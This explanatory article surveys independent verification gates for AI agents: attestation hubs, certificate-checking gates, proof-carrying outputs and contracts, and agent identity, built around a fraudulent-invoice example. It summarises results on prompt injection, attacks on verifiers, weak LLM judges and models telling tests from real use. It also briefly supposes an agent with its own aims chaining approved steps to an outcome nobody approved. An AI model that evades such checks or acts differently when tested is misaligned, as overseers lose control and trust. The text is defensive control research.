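# Independent verification of facts as a control on frontier AI systems

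## Claims, evidence and what makes a check independent

Independent verification of facts is a proposed way to control advanced AI systems. A consequential step, such as a payment, a software release or the deployment of a new model, goes ahead only when someone has checked the facts that justify it. The check must come from a source that neither the AI system nor its developer controls.

The proposal concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Many of these systems are agents, which use tools to do things such as send messages, run code or move money. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) observes that agents now plan tasks of many steps and change official records without a person approving each one. The paper proposes a remedy drawn from older institutions, such as medical prescribing.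 A doctor in the United States who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a clearance for drug interactions and a valid registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration, each from a different source. The prescription cannot go ahead without this evidence, but nobody audits the doctor's reasoning.

### An invoice with a new bank account

Suppose a company lets an agent handle its bills. An invoice arrives from a long-standing supplier for goods the company ordered, and the only unusual thing about it is that the bank account has changed. The agent asks to pay it. Suppliers do change banks, so the invoice may be genuine. It may also come from a fraudster who has broken into the supplier's email, a scheme that police and banks call business email compromise. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts losses from this fraud at $3 billion for 2025, second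 only to investment fraud.

Before the money goes, the company needs answers to four questions:

1. Which agent is asking, and on whose behalf? (identity)
2. May that agent make this payment? (authorisation)
3. Does the new account really belong to the supplier? (the fact on which the decision turns)
4. Can the company rely on the record or device behind that answer? (physical trust, where the answer depends on hardware, sensors and premises)

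A yes to any three still leaves room for fraud or error. A program that has stolen the agent's credentials can pay a genuine supplier twice, or weeks early as a favour to someone in the supplier's office, and the company's log will show the wrong agent. The right agent, acting without authorisation, can pay the right account for an invoice that a manager had put on hold. If the account belongs to someone else, a genuine agent acting within its limits pays a thief, and a sound bank register doesn't prevent this if nobody consults it or if somebody looks up the old account instead. The worst case is when a fraudster has already altered the supplier's entry in the company's own files, because the new account then matches the file and the agent's identity and permission are also in order.

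An action can be properly authorised, with good records to prove it, and still rest on a false fact. Two payment schemes for agents, AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, use signed mandates which, as *PCM* (2026) describes them, record who authorised a purchase, under what constraints and until when. A valid mandate to pay the supplier does not show that the account receiving the money belongs to the supplier. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, makes the same distinction with refunds: an agent may have permission to refund a charge, and the refund may go through, even though nothing the agent had seen beforehand established that the charge was a duplicate. According to the study, evidence also has to be about the particular thing in question, so another charge's amount cannot support a refund merely because the figures match. By the same reasoning,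 ten years of payments to the supplier's old account are not evidence that the new account is the supplier's.

### From claim to certificate

Most facts about the invoice do not matter to the decision. Under the test Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026) propose in *Hallucination as Exploit*, a fact is critical to an action if flipping it, with the user's instruction and the company's policy held fixed, changes the correct decision between allowing the action, asking a person and blocking it. The term "decision-relevant fact" extends this idea to the deployment of a whole model as well as a single payment. Who owns the account is decision-relevant, while the typeface of the invoice usually is not.

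A claim is a statement that the party being judged presents as true. If an agent writes "The supplier has moved to this account" in a payment request, that is a claim, however confident the wording. Evidence is material that someone other than the claimant can use to test the claim. The verifier is the person, institution, program or device that tests it. A verifier that accepts a claim can issue a certificate, a signed or typed record that a particular fact holds, with its scope and time. The gate is the mechanism that lets the action proceed only if verifiers have confirmed the required facts. It applies a policy that people have declared in advance and, as *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) puts it, "does not invent certainty". *Agentic process evidence* (2026) places the gate outside the agent and has it block the action whenever evidence is missing or does not match.

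The distinction between claim and evidence matters when a model's output can trigger an action. A wrong caption under a picture is a poor answer, but a wrong field read off an invoice can set off a payment. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't count the model's own text as evidence, and they don't let the component that proposes an action certify the fact that permits it. They audited 500 tasks to see how often an unsupported claim about a critical fact led to an unsafe action. It did so every time for an agent with no defences, 49.6 per cent of the time for an agent that relied on safety instructions in its prompt, and never when the action needed certificates. Zhang and colleagues stress that the last result depends on the verifiers being right.

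A certificate can still be wrong. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, the gate confirms that a particular source signed a statement, but not that the statement is true. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly notes that when an organisation signs a record of its own agents' actions, the signature commits it to the record but does not prove that the actions happened. When a verifier certifies a false statement, the error is called a false acceptance, and in the invoice case it costs the company its money.

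### Three conditions of independence

A check is independent when the party being checked cannot determine the check's evidence, method or result. This means that the party cannot write the evidence, the verifier does not share the party's errors, and the verifier has no stake in the result.

Banks have long taught their customers to apply the rule about evidence to payment requests. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* warns against confirming a request through a phone number or email address that came with it. An agent that calls the number on the invoice may reach the fraudster, who will confirm the new account. The company should place the call itself, using a number it already had. Cloned voices have already persuaded people to send money, as Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer describe in their August 2025 essay *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, published on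 Schneier on Security.

The same weakness appears in the logs of AI agents. *Notarized Agents* (2026) assumes an adversary who can edit everything an agent records locally and who may control the operator's audit systems. It proposes that the receiving service sign a receipt with a key the operator does not hold. *Between Spark and Silicon* applies the rule directly to the agent, which gets no write access to the authoritative checks or their outcomes.

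Shared errors are harder to spot because they can occur without anyone being dishonest. A second program that reads the same forged invoice will probably accept it too. Zhang and colleagues tested five versions of a language-model judge that reviewed proposed actions. All five were built on GPT-5.4, the OpenAI model that had also planned the tasks in their main benchmark. The judges let through between 79 and 99 per cent of the unsafe actions. It is hard to tell from those figures how much of this comes from using the same model as judge and planner, and how much from the difficulty of the attacks. Either way, a check by a similar model reading similar material is weak protection.

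A check is also less independent when the checker has an interest in the result. A broker who earns a fee when a payment clears is a poor judge of whether it should clear, even if the broker has good evidence and knows how to read it. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) call for outside checks on AI deployments partly because evidence that a party reports about itself may be incomplete or conflicted. They want reviewers to examine how the evidence was produced, and they want conflicts of interest disclosed. A developer with a launch date can be a bad verifier of its own model without lying, if it stops looking for problems once the results are good enough.

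Verification of Payee, an existing bank service, meets these conditions fairly well but falls short of what the company needs. Since 9 October 2025, banks have had to offer it at no extra charge on euro transfers. According to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025), when a payer starts a transfer, their bank asks the payee's bank whether the name matches the account. The reply is a match, a close match, no match, or that verification is not possible. The payer then decides whether to continue.

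Neither the agent nor whoever forged the invoice can write to the records of the payee's bank. The bank never sees the invoice, so a convincing forgery does not fool it, and it has little to gain from reporting a false match on one transfer. But the service checks only whether a name and an account go together, not whether the supplier asked for the change. A fraudster who opens an account under a name very like the supplier's, and prints that name on the invoice, could get a match. The payer may also go ahead after a "no match", in which case the payment is still routed by account number and the bank is not responsible if it goes astray. When the payer is an agent, the party under scrutiny decides whether to heed the check. The company would still want to ring the supplier about the invoice, and it would want the bank's answer to go to something other than the agent.

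### Formal, empirical and institutional verifiers

Konrad and colleagues sort verifiers into three classes by how they reach an answer. Formal verifiers give a decisive answer inside a system of exact rules. They include proof assistants, which check mathematical proofs line by line, and cryptographic checks. A program that checks the signature on the agent's payment mandate can establish whether the holder of a certain key signed that exact text, but not whether someone had stolen the key, because its rules don't cover theft.

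Empirical verifiers work by observation and give probable rather than certain answers. Standard examples are clinical trials, crash statistics and the monitoring of products in use. Konrad and colleagues also include software test suites, because even a very large suite leaves some cases untried. The company could run a small empirical check by sending one cent to the new account and calling the supplier on the old phone number to ask whether it arrived.

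Institutional verifiers rely on the authority of an office or a profession. Konrad and colleagues call them social-normative and have in mind decisions that affect people's rights and opportunities, such as those in credit, hiring and criminal justice, where no proof or experiment settles whether a decision was legitimate. In a slightly wider sense, the payee's bank is also an institutional verifier, because its authority comes from keeping the record of who holds the account.

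### Evaluation, monitoring and explanation

Three other activities are often called verification. The first, evaluation, measures what a system can do. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists evaluation under assessment and has a separate heading for verification, which covers the ability of developers or third parties to verify claims about a system's development, behaviour, capabilities and safety. An evaluation might show that the agent reads nearly all invoices correctly, but not whether it has read a particular invoice correctly. Evaluation results can also become claims that others want to verify. When a developer reports that its model failed a test of dangerous skills, someone else may want to verify that the test was run on the model being released and that the model performed as well as it could. A model that can distinguish tests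 from real use may behave differently after the test. Konrad and colleagues cite work by Needham and colleagues in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model of 2025, scored 0.83 at distinguishing transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Human readers scored 0.92.

Monitoring means watching the system act. The usual tools for agents intercept each tool call and check the tool's name, its parameters and the form of the reply. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that this works well for rules about the calls themselves, such as a limit on how many an agent may make. But a transfer to a thief's account looks like any other transfer, because the fact that distinguishes it is in an outside record that the monitor never consults. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) distinguishes a denial before an action, which stops it, from a denial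 afterwards, which only withholds the result. Only the first kind can enforce a rule against an irreversible operation.

An explanation shows how a system reached its output, but the output could still be false. The agent in the invoice case might give a sensible account of why it accepted the new bank details even if those details were false. Konrad and colleagues do not object to research into how models work internally, but they argue that approval to use a system should not depend on it. Hospitals let surgeons operate based on examinations, supervised practice and monitored results, without a theory of the surgeon's cognition. Konrad and colleagues also cite a clinical study by Basu and colleagues, which found a gap of 53 percentage points between the share of hazards detectable in a model's internal representations and the share reflected in its output.

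### Checking one's own system and someone else's

How hard a system is to check depends heavily on who controls it. In *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, a short talk, Trager (2025) distinguishes two kinds of verification. In internal verification, the kind familiar to computer scientists, the verifier controls the system and can interrogate it. In external verification, someone else controls the system and tries to signal to the verifier that it has the right properties. External verification has all the technical difficulties of the internal kind, plus new ones that arise because the other party chooses what to reveal.

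The company in the example can read its own agent's logs, hold the agent's credentials and stop it. If the supplier also uses an agent, the company sees only the messages that agent sends. According to *PCM*, neither of two common protocols, A2A for messages between agents and MCP for connecting models to tools, lets the company check the other agent's account of its own actions without relying on that agent.

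Whether a file counts as evidence or as part of a claim therefore depends on who is reading it. For the company's accountant, a log that the agent could not alter is evidence about the agent. For an outside auditor checking whether the company supervised its agent properly, the same log is part of the company's claim, because the company could have edited it. Likewise, a frontier developer's internal test records are part of the developer's claim when a regulator or a rival government asks about them.

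Trager thinks the external task matters most where developers compete. If researchers find a way to make models safer at every level of performance, each developer may use the gain to increase performance, fearing that the others will push ahead, and end up hardly safer than before. Developers would have less reason to push performance if each could verify that the others were holding back. This argument is based on a simple model of competition, without supporting data, and assumes that developers would keep to a bargain once they could check it. For domestic checks, Trager suggests that companies that rent out computing power could act as regulatory intermediaries, much as financial institutions do.

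## How a gate turns verified facts into permission to act

The company with the altered invoice needs a gate, separate from its agent, to receive the bank's answer and act on it. Researchers published several designs for such a gate in 2026. In all of them the agent may propose any action, but no action goes ahead until the facts have been checked. The designs differ in what counts as a check: a signed answer from an outside institution, a certificate from a small program that reads the same page as the agent, or a mathematical proof.

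### Signed answers tied to one transaction

An ordinary agent holds the credentials for its tools, so it can pay as soon as it decides to. Salfeld-Nebgen's design takes the credentials away. The agent becomes a courier that collects evidence and delivers it to a separate program, the hub, and only the hub can authorise the action. Applied to the invoice, the procedure would run like this:

1. The agent declares what it intends to do, which is to pay this invoice into this account. The hub replies with a random identifier for the request and a list of the attestations it requires. An attestation here is a signed statement that one precondition holds.
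2. The agent takes the identifier to each source on the list. The supplier's bank might answer for the name on the account, the warehouse for the delivery, and an employee who has rung the supplier for the change of bank. Each source checks its one condition and signs a message containing its own name, the identifier, an expiry time and the answer.
3. The agent hands the messages to the hub, which checks each signature against a key registered in advance. The hub rejects the request if an identifier differs, a message has expired or an attestation is missing.
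4. The hub feeds the verified answers into a fixed policy. Unless the policy permits the payment, nothing happens.
5. If the policy does permit it, the hub either pays or gives the agent a token with narrowly limited powers. It also enters the decision and the evidence in a log.

Each signature covers the answer, the identifier and the expiry time, so changing any of them invalidates the signature. The agent therefore cannot reuse the warehouse's answer about last month's delivery or extend an answer that has expired. It also cannot sign an answer of its own, because it holds none of the sources' keys.

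The policy can be as simple as Salfeld-Nebgen's sample for software releases, which permits a release if the tests passed and cover at least 80 per cent of the code, at least two reviewers have approved it and left no comments open, and a security scan found no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities. The same answers always produce the same decision, so an auditor can check a decision later by rerunning the policy. One approval can also depend on another. In a prescribing example, the hub approves a prescription for a transferred patient only if it has a signed receipt showing that the release of the patient's medical records went through the same procedure.

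Checking some preconditions, such as whether a drug dose is right, requires a calculation rather than a lookup. The agent may run approved code itself if it submits proof that exactly that code produced the result. The proof can come from protected hardware, or it can be a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret data behind it.

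The log is tamper-evident because each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the entries before it, so changing an old record invalidates every later one. An outsider can recheck any decision by testing the signatures, matching the identifiers, rerunning the policy and following the chain of fingerprints. An operator could still rebuild the chain from the altered entry onwards, so somebody else should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint. Public transparency logs, which Salfeld-Nebgen mentions as ready-made infrastructure, keep such copies.

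The paper presents a working prototype but no measurements of how often the hub errs or how much delay it adds. Salfeld-Nebgen expects collecting several attestations to be too burdensome for routine, high-volume operations. Another weakness is that the facts may change between the source's check and the hub's action, for example if a licence lapses or a new drug interaction is discovered. Expiry times shorten this gap but don't eliminate it. For facts that can change abruptly, the paper recommends a very short expiry time or a fresh check just before the action.

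A more serious problem is that an agent can reach a harmful result through steps that each pass. The hub checks the preconditions of the declared action but cannot check whether that action serves what the user wanted. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes this and suggests human review of novel or unusual patterns. The limitation matters most for a capable agent with aims of its own, which could look for a sequence of approved steps whose combined result nobody would have approved.

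### Certificates from programs that read the page

The hub works only if somebody outside can answer the question. No outside party can confirm much of what agents act on, such as a button on a web page, an address in an email or an amount in a scanned document. Zhang and colleagues designed what they call evidence-carrying agents for these cases. A model that handles both images and text reads the page and proposes an action. Separately, simple verifier programs read the same page. One parses its code, another recognises the text in its image, and a third reads the accessibility tree, the structured description that browsers provide for screen readers. The gate takes its facts from these programs and ignores what the model writes about the page.

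Each certificate has eight fields: the type of fact, its value, the region of the page, the source, the verifier, a confidence score, the time and a trust label. A text-recognition program might certify that the words "Pay Vendor A" appear, with a confidence of 0.93 and a label that marks them as untrusted visual content. The certificate establishes that the words are on the page but gives them no authority as an instruction.

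An action needs a certificate for each decision-relevant fact, meaning any fact that would change the correct decision if it were false instead of true, or true instead of false. Zhang and colleagues call these facts action-critical predicates, where a predicate is a statement that is either true or false. The definition assumes that a correct decision exists and that somebody could recognise it, so it helps people write a good list of facts but cannot generate the list for them.

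The list for each kind of action is called its schema. The schema for sending an email requires that the recipient is trusted, the body reflects what the user intended, and the user is allowed to send the attachment. Zhang and colleagues wrote five schemas, for clicking, typing, opening a web address, sending, and extracting data, with three or four predicates each. A schema for the company's payment might require that the account belongs to the supplier and that the supplier has confirmed the change.

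The gate compares the schema with the certificates and returns one of three answers:

- **Allow**, if certificates of the right type, with enough confidence and trust, support every fact in the schema.
- **Ask**, if the evidence is incomplete but somebody could reverse the action.
- **Block**, if the evidence contradicts the action or the required source is missing.

A bank transfer to a thief is hard to reverse, so the gate should block a transfer when the evidence has gaps. Zhang and colleagues would still have a human confirm financial transfers and other high-impact actions.

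Because an attacker may have written the page the verifiers read, the design relies on sources the attacker cannot write: the user's own instruction, the browser's or operating system's record of where content came from, and lists of approved parties that the company keeps outside the page. None of these contains the owner of a new bank account unless somebody has put it there. The verifiers could establish which account number the invoice shows, but to establish who owns the account, the gate would need the kind of outside source that Salfeld-Nebgen's hub consults.

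### A bound on wrong approvals

Zhang and colleagues also state how likely their gate is to err. They call a fact unsupported if it is false, absent or derived only from untrusted content. The bound concerns the probability that such a fact turns a decision that should have been "ask" or "block" into "allow":

P(wrong allow) ≤ δ(schema) + δ(implementation) + Σ ε(*p*)

Here δ(schema) is the chance that the schema omits a critical fact, and δ(implementation) is the chance that the action bypasses the gate through a software flaw. Each ε(*p*) is a verifier's false-acceptance rate for one fact, and the sum runs over the unsupported facts. The bound holds because a wrong approval requires an incomplete schema, a bypass, or at least one false certificate, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances.

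Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the payment schema has a 0.01 chance of omitting something critical and the software a 0.001 chance of a bypass. The check on the account's owner wrongly accepts with probability 0.02, and the call to the supplier with probability 0.005. When both facts are unsupported, the bound is

0.01 + 0.001 + 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.036

or 3.6 per cent. This is a figure for bad invoices. It does not tell the company what share of all its payments will go wrong, which also depends on how many bad invoices arrive.

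The figure is also looser than it needs to be. The gate requires a certificate for every fact in the schema, so when both facts are unsupported, both verifiers must err before the gate releases the money. The chance of that is at most the smaller of their two error rates, 0.005, which reduces the total to 0.016. If only the ownership of the account is unsupported, the total is 0.031. The simple sum covers every case, so no one needs to know which facts are false to use it.

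The terms of the bound behave differently over time. A verifier that errs at random might let through two forged invoices in a hundred, but a schema that omits the critical fact affects every payment of that kind until somebody notices. The 0.01 in the example is therefore a measure of doubt about a single document, the schema, and if that doubt proves justified, the losses will occur together.

*Proof of Execution* (2026), a related design, similarly separates its cryptographic assumptions from its assumptions about how people deploy the system. The deployment assumptions enter its bound as named error terms, including one for whether the record of actions is complete. The paper also shows that the record is complete if the component that carries out actions is the only one that holds the credentials for them. Engineers estimating a term like δ(implementation) can therefore look for other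 copies of the credentials.

### What the experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues' largest test replayed 7,488 tasks from six public benchmarks, of which 4,805 called for the agent to do something unsafe. GPT-5.4 had planned the tasks, and the researchers supplied certificates that they assumed to be correct. The gate blocked all of the unsafe actions and allowed all of the harmless ones. Because the gate blocks every action that lacks the right certificates, it could have failed this test only if its code or schema were wrong. The researchers describe the replay as a sanity check.

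The replay is more informative about the alternatives, such as safety instructions in the prompt, which let through 58 per cent of the unsafe actions. They let through 51 per cent when an attacker had planted orders in a page or an email (prompt injection), and 86 per cent on the 1,000 tasks that involved a false belief and no planted order. An instruction to ignore suspicious orders gives little protection when the page contains only a false fact, as the altered invoice does.

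Removing any one part of the design, such as the trust labels or some of the schema's predicates, let every unsafe action through. Letting the planning model issue its own certificates had the same effect. These results show which parts the logic depends on, but the exact percentages deserve little weight. The undefended agent also let through 100 per cent of unsafe actions, although a live model would presumably have refused some of the tasks.

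In the first of two smaller tests, an end-to-end test, the verifiers had to extract their certificates from the content of 200 tasks: 60 harmless ones, 70 with planted orders and 70 with false beliefs. The gate let through none of the 140 unsafe actions and all 60 harmless tasks. The second test used 120 tasks in a real browser. The gate let through none of the 85 unsafe actions and 30 of the 35 harmless ones. It referred the other five to the user because it could not verify the web address. Zhang and colleagues generated the end-to-end tasks themselves, so those results show only that the verifiers can work on the kinds of attack their designers had thought of.

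Observing no failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero, so the paper gives upper limits from the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions. For no failures in *n* attempts, the upper end of the 95 per cent interval is about 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84). The paper's abstract reports its limits alongside the total numbers of tasks, 200 and 120, but the formula reproduces them only if *n* is the number of unsafe tasks. That is the right denominator because a harmless task gives the gate no chance to allow something unsafe.

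| Test | Where the certificates came from | Unsafe attempts | Allowed | Upper limit (95%) | Kind of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed traces | Assumed correct | 4,805 | 0 | 0.08% | By design |
| End-to-end tasks | Extracted from content | 140 | 0 | 2.67% | Measured |
| Browser tasks | Extracted from live pages | 85 | 0 | 4.3% | Measured |
| Attacks on the verifiers, after fixes | Verifiers under attack | 1,700 | 0 | 0.22% | Measured |

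The last row has a misleading denominator, which makes its result look much stronger than the two above it. Zhang and colleagues attacked the verifiers directly, with 100 instances in each of 17 categories. Before they hardened the system, 15 per cent of an earlier set of 1,500 got past the gate, and after four fixes none of the 1,700 did. However, the individual verifiers accepted either all 100 instances in a category or none of them, so each category is closer to one trial than to a hundred. If the 17 categories were treated as the sample, the same formula would give an upper limit of about 18 per cent. The paper also gives a limit of 2.6 per cent for each category taken alone. The formula behind its other limits gives 3.7 per cent for no failures in 100, so Zhang and colleagues probably used a one-sided interval for the lower figure.

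This pattern is also a problem for the error bound. A false-acceptance rate of 0.02 is meaningful when invoices arrive by chance, but an attacker who finds a weakness will send only what gets through. Even after the fixes, attacks in four of the 17 categories fooled the verifier they targeted every time, and the gate held because it also used other verifiers. Removing one fix raised the bypass rate for one category from zero to 100 per cent, and removing another raised it to 25 per cent. In a separate stress test of the software that reads pages, none of the 493 attacks on the content succeeded, but 428 of the 600 attacks that presupposed compromised infrastructure (71 per cent) did.

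The 500-task audit counts unsupported claims rather than tasks, and it covered 1,103 unsupported critical claims. It drew on the replayed benchmarks, so the absence of unsafe actions with the gate is again largely a result of the design. A single fixed rubric produced the labels, and no human annotators checked them independently. Instead, the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to relabel 150 of the claims. It agreed with the rubric 95 per cent of the time on whether a claim was critical, but only 33 per cent on whether trusted evidence supported it. The rubric used the source labels, while Claude saw only the text of the claims and tended to believe those that mentioned a trusted instruction. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that an agent's wording is a poor guide to the evidence behind its claims.

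The researchers also tested five language-model judges, which let through 79 to 99 per cent of the unsafe actions. This result matters because a second model is the cheapest kind of gate to build. Extra effort improved the judges only a little. One that filled in a structured form for each predicate allowed 85 per cent of the unsafe actions, and taking a majority vote over five answers raised this to 88 per cent, which suggests that the errors were not random. A judge prompted to think again about possible attacks did best, but it approved only 71 per cent of the harmless actions.

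Another judge, modelled on Progent, a defence that restricts an agent to what its instructions require, blocked all 40 unsafe actions in a standard set. When the researchers wrote 30 new tasks to exploit the judge's reasoning, it allowed seven, while the gate blocked all 30. With so few tasks, the judge's true failure rate could be as high as 41 per cent. The judge took about 4.5 seconds per decision, while the gate took less than a millisecond, or up to 200 milliseconds including evidence extraction.

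The gate had an advantage in these comparisons because it received labels recording where each piece of content came from, while the judges had to work this out from text. Some judges had the list of predicates, but none had the certificates. The experiments therefore cannot separate the benefit of a fixed rule from that of better evidence. A fairer test would give a judge the same certificates, and models newer than GPT-5.4 might use them well.

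### Answers that come with a proof

Certificates of this kind report observations, which can be mistaken. Other designs require the AI system to supply a proof, which a program can check line by line. This approach descends from proof-carrying code, which Necula introduced in 1997. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it is safe, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof may take long and clever work, but checking one is routine, so an untrusted AI system can be given the job of finding it.

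*Certified control*, an earlier design for self-driving cars, divided the work in the same way. The car's main controller, which may include machine learning, assembles signed sensor readings into a certificate as evidence that its next move is safe, and a much smaller monitor checks the certificate. Its designers tested it in simulation and on a small racing car, with certificates for the distance to obstacles and for staying in lane.

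Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, extend the idea to language models' answers and call it proof-carrying output. A named authority, such as a tax office, publishes a rule φ in a formal language. The rule takes signed inputs *x* and an output *y*, and a program can always work out whether the output complies, written φ(*x*, *y*) = 1. The AI system returns its output with a proof that it complies, and whoever wants to use the output must have independent programs check the proof.

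Before acting, the user also records a cryptographic commitment to the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the checker's version and the time in a ledger that allows additions but no changes. The commitment prevents the user from changing these contents later and keeps them hidden unless an auditor asks the user to reveal them. The user then cannot deny having relied on that answer or claim to have checked it earlier than they did. Avni and colleagues demonstrate the method on computing tax, on whether a self-driving car complied with its rules, and on the transparency of recommendations.

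This is a different kind of assurance from a good average score. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* points out that high average accuracy does not guarantee a correct answer on any particular input. The paper proposes training models to prove to a verifier that each answer is correct. A model may still fail to produce a correct answer or a proof, but the verifier will not accept a wrong answer, whatever the input and whichever model produced it. When the model fails, the user therefore gets no answer instead of a wrong one.

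In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) shows how to translate a rule into a form that cryptography can check. Each condition becomes an arithmetic expression that equals zero when the condition holds and is positive when it fails. "*s* equals *t*" becomes (*s* − *t*)². "Both conditions hold" becomes the sum of their expressions, because two non-negative numbers add up to zero only if both are zero. "At least one holds" becomes the product.

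A rule might require the payment to equal the invoice total and the account number to match the bank's record. Its expression is (payment − total)² + (account − recorded account)², which must equal zero. A payment of €500 on a €500 invoice into the recorded account gives 0 + 0 = 0. If the agent pays €510 into the same account, the result is 100 and the rule fails. The agent attaches a short cryptographic proof that the expression equals zero. The receiving system can check this proof without repeating the calculation and, if the designers choose, without seeing the private data. Gabbay sets out the mathematics and a plan for using it with agents, but leaves for future work the question of how much computation is needed to produce the proofs.

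The newest and most developed design of this group gives the agent a contract and asks for a proof before every tool call. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, have the parties write down what must stay true throughout a task, along with a model of what each tool might do. A program called the Airlock holds whatever the contract protects and is the agent's only route to the outside world. When the agent wants to use a tool, the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove. The proof must cover every situation that fits what the agent can see, and it has two parts:

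- at least one outcome is possible under the tool's model;
- every outcome possible under that model satisfies the contract.

The first part is needed in case the model does not cover a call. The model would then list no outcomes for that call, so the claim that all of them comply would be true only because there were none to check.

In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent with a budget of €2,000 for bookings. The agent has already committed €900 to a hotel. It can prove that another booking capped at €1,100 keeps to the contract, since 900 + 1,100 = 2,000. No proof exists for €1,101, so the Airlock will not make that booking, whatever reason the agent gives. The proof must also remain valid under any changes that may happen while the Airlock checks it, such as a new message or a cancelled room.

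Ciliberto and colleagues consider this an improvement on gates with a fixed policy. The author of a fixed policy must foresee every situation in which a permitted action could do harm, and will tend to forbid safe actions or leave gaps. In their design, the author states the condition to preserve, such as staying within the total budget, and the agent can choose the number, size and order of the payments if it can justify each one. They prove that the contract then holds at every moment, even if the agent is hostile.

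The guarantee depends on assumptions about everything except the agent. The proof checker and the Airlock must work, the tool models must include everything the tools and their surroundings can do, and the contract must express what the parties want. Writing the tool models takes much of the same foresight as writing a policy. If the model of the booking tool leaves out a cancellation fee, the agent can prove that it is within budget and still overspend. Ciliberto and colleagues say that such models can serve many contracts once written, which would spread the effort. They have checked the theory in Lean, a language for formal proofs, but it is still an open question whether agents can find the proofs they need efficiently enough for ordinary use.

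### Missing preconditions and the specification gap

The travel contract also shows that an agent can prove it followed the terms without giving the family what they want. Some terms need judgement, so the parties appoint what the paper calls an expert, a fixed model with a fixed prompt that rates hotels from photos and reviews, and agree to treat its ratings as true. The agent may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock can guarantee that the recorded rating met this threshold, but not that the family will find the hotel pleasant. Neither the clauses nor the goal specifies where the hotel must be, so unless the booking tool limits the choice, an agent could prove full compliance and still book a hotel in the wrong town.

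Gabbay uses the term "specification gap" for the difference between an encoded rule and the safety, law or ethics it was meant to capture. A proof shows that the encoded rule holds, given the assumptions of the proof system, but not that the rule was a good one, or even that the software that translated it into arithmetic had no bugs. The gap "cannot be closed by mathematics, logic or cryptography alone", because what people want from a rule is not itself a formal statement that a program could check the rule against.

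Gates with simpler rules have the same problem when the rules omit a precondition. Salfeld-Nebgen's sample policy for releasing software checks whether the tests passed, but the sample message from the testing service has no field for the version tested. If the declared intent doesn't identify the version either, the policy would permit a release even if the tests, the review and the security scan each covered a different version. An example in a paper can leave out such details for brevity, but a company that copied it might not notice the omission, because a missing condition produces no error message.

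Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens when a model writes the list. Experts defined 50 predicates for 12 software tools, and GPT-5.4 drafted schemas for the same tools. The drafts contained 46 per cent of the experts' predicates on a strict count, and 88 per cent on a looser count that groups similar conditions together. Attacks on the drafts exposed further omissions, and repairing those raised the looser figure to 96 per cent. Experts then added the rest in less than a minute per tool. The paper's summary reports a rise from 46 to 100 per cent, but this compares the strict count at the start with the looser count at the end.

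The 100 per cent is also relative to the experts' own list, so a condition they never thought of is missing from both the schemas and the list. Zhang and colleagues prove that a program can check a schema for completeness if people can list all the kinds of effect a tool has, but they call a schema complete if at least one predicate guards each kind of effect. A payment schema that checks only the amount would meet this standard for the transfer of funds, and the altered invoice would pass.

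The papers on proof-based designs acknowledge this gap and handle it differently. Avni and colleagues limit their claims to rules that a program can decide, and treat the correctness of the rule, the authenticity of the inputs and free-form prose as separate problems. This is a fair limit for a theorem, and the proof is still useful for tax, where the law is written down and many of the inputs come from employers and banks. It adds very little for the invoice, because the company can add up the invoice correctly without a proof and its difficulty is that an input may be false. Gabbay assigns the gap to governance and risk management, with future work on auditable templates for common actions and on independent review of policies.

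Ciliberto and colleagues go further and make the remaining assumptions part of the agreement. Before signing, the parties review the evidence for the tool models, agree that the clauses and the chosen experts express the protection they want, and record who is responsible for each unproved assumption. Reviewed templates for payments, bookings and document access would save them from writing every contract from scratch, and would give people more chances to find each mistake. If a template omits something, every contract that uses it will omit it too. But making a named person responsible for an assumption, such as that the account belongs to the supplier, gives that person a reason to ask what evidence supports it.

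## Identity: knowing which system is acting

Suppose that the company's agent, before paying the altered invoice, asks the supplier's agent whether the new bank account is genuine, and a yes comes back. The company now needs to know who sent the yes. There are four parties it might want to identify, and a check that identifies one of them can leave the others unknown:

- the running agent, meaning the particular program that sent the message;
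- the model version that produced the text;
- the person or firm the agent acts for, in this case the supplier;
- the user who asks for access to a model, who matters when a law or a provider's rules reserve the model for certain people.

The agent and the model version are separate because the supplier can replace the model and keep the rest of the agent, including its name. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an agent as a model inside a harness, the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds back the results, plus a scaffold that provides tools and memory. The firm and the user are separate too, because the supplier's model provider sees requests from the supplier's account but may never learn which clerk typed them.

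### What a signature establishes

A program usually proves its identity with a pair of keys, keeping one private and publishing the other. Only the holder of the private key can sign with it, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. A certificate authority issues an identity certificate, which records that a public key belongs to a particular name until a particular date.

The company could check the supplier's agent like this:

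1. The agent presents its certificate, and the company checks the authority's signature and the expiry date.
2. The company sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The agent signs the challenge and its answer together with its private key.
4. The company checks the signature against the public key in the certificate.

A certificate proves little by itself, because anyone can copy it. The signature shows that whoever replied controls the private key. The random number, like the identifier in Salfeld-Nebgen's design, shows that the reply isn't an old one being reused. A fraudster who has broken into the supplier's email but doesn't have the key fails at the third step, so the procedure would stop the ordinary version of the fraud.

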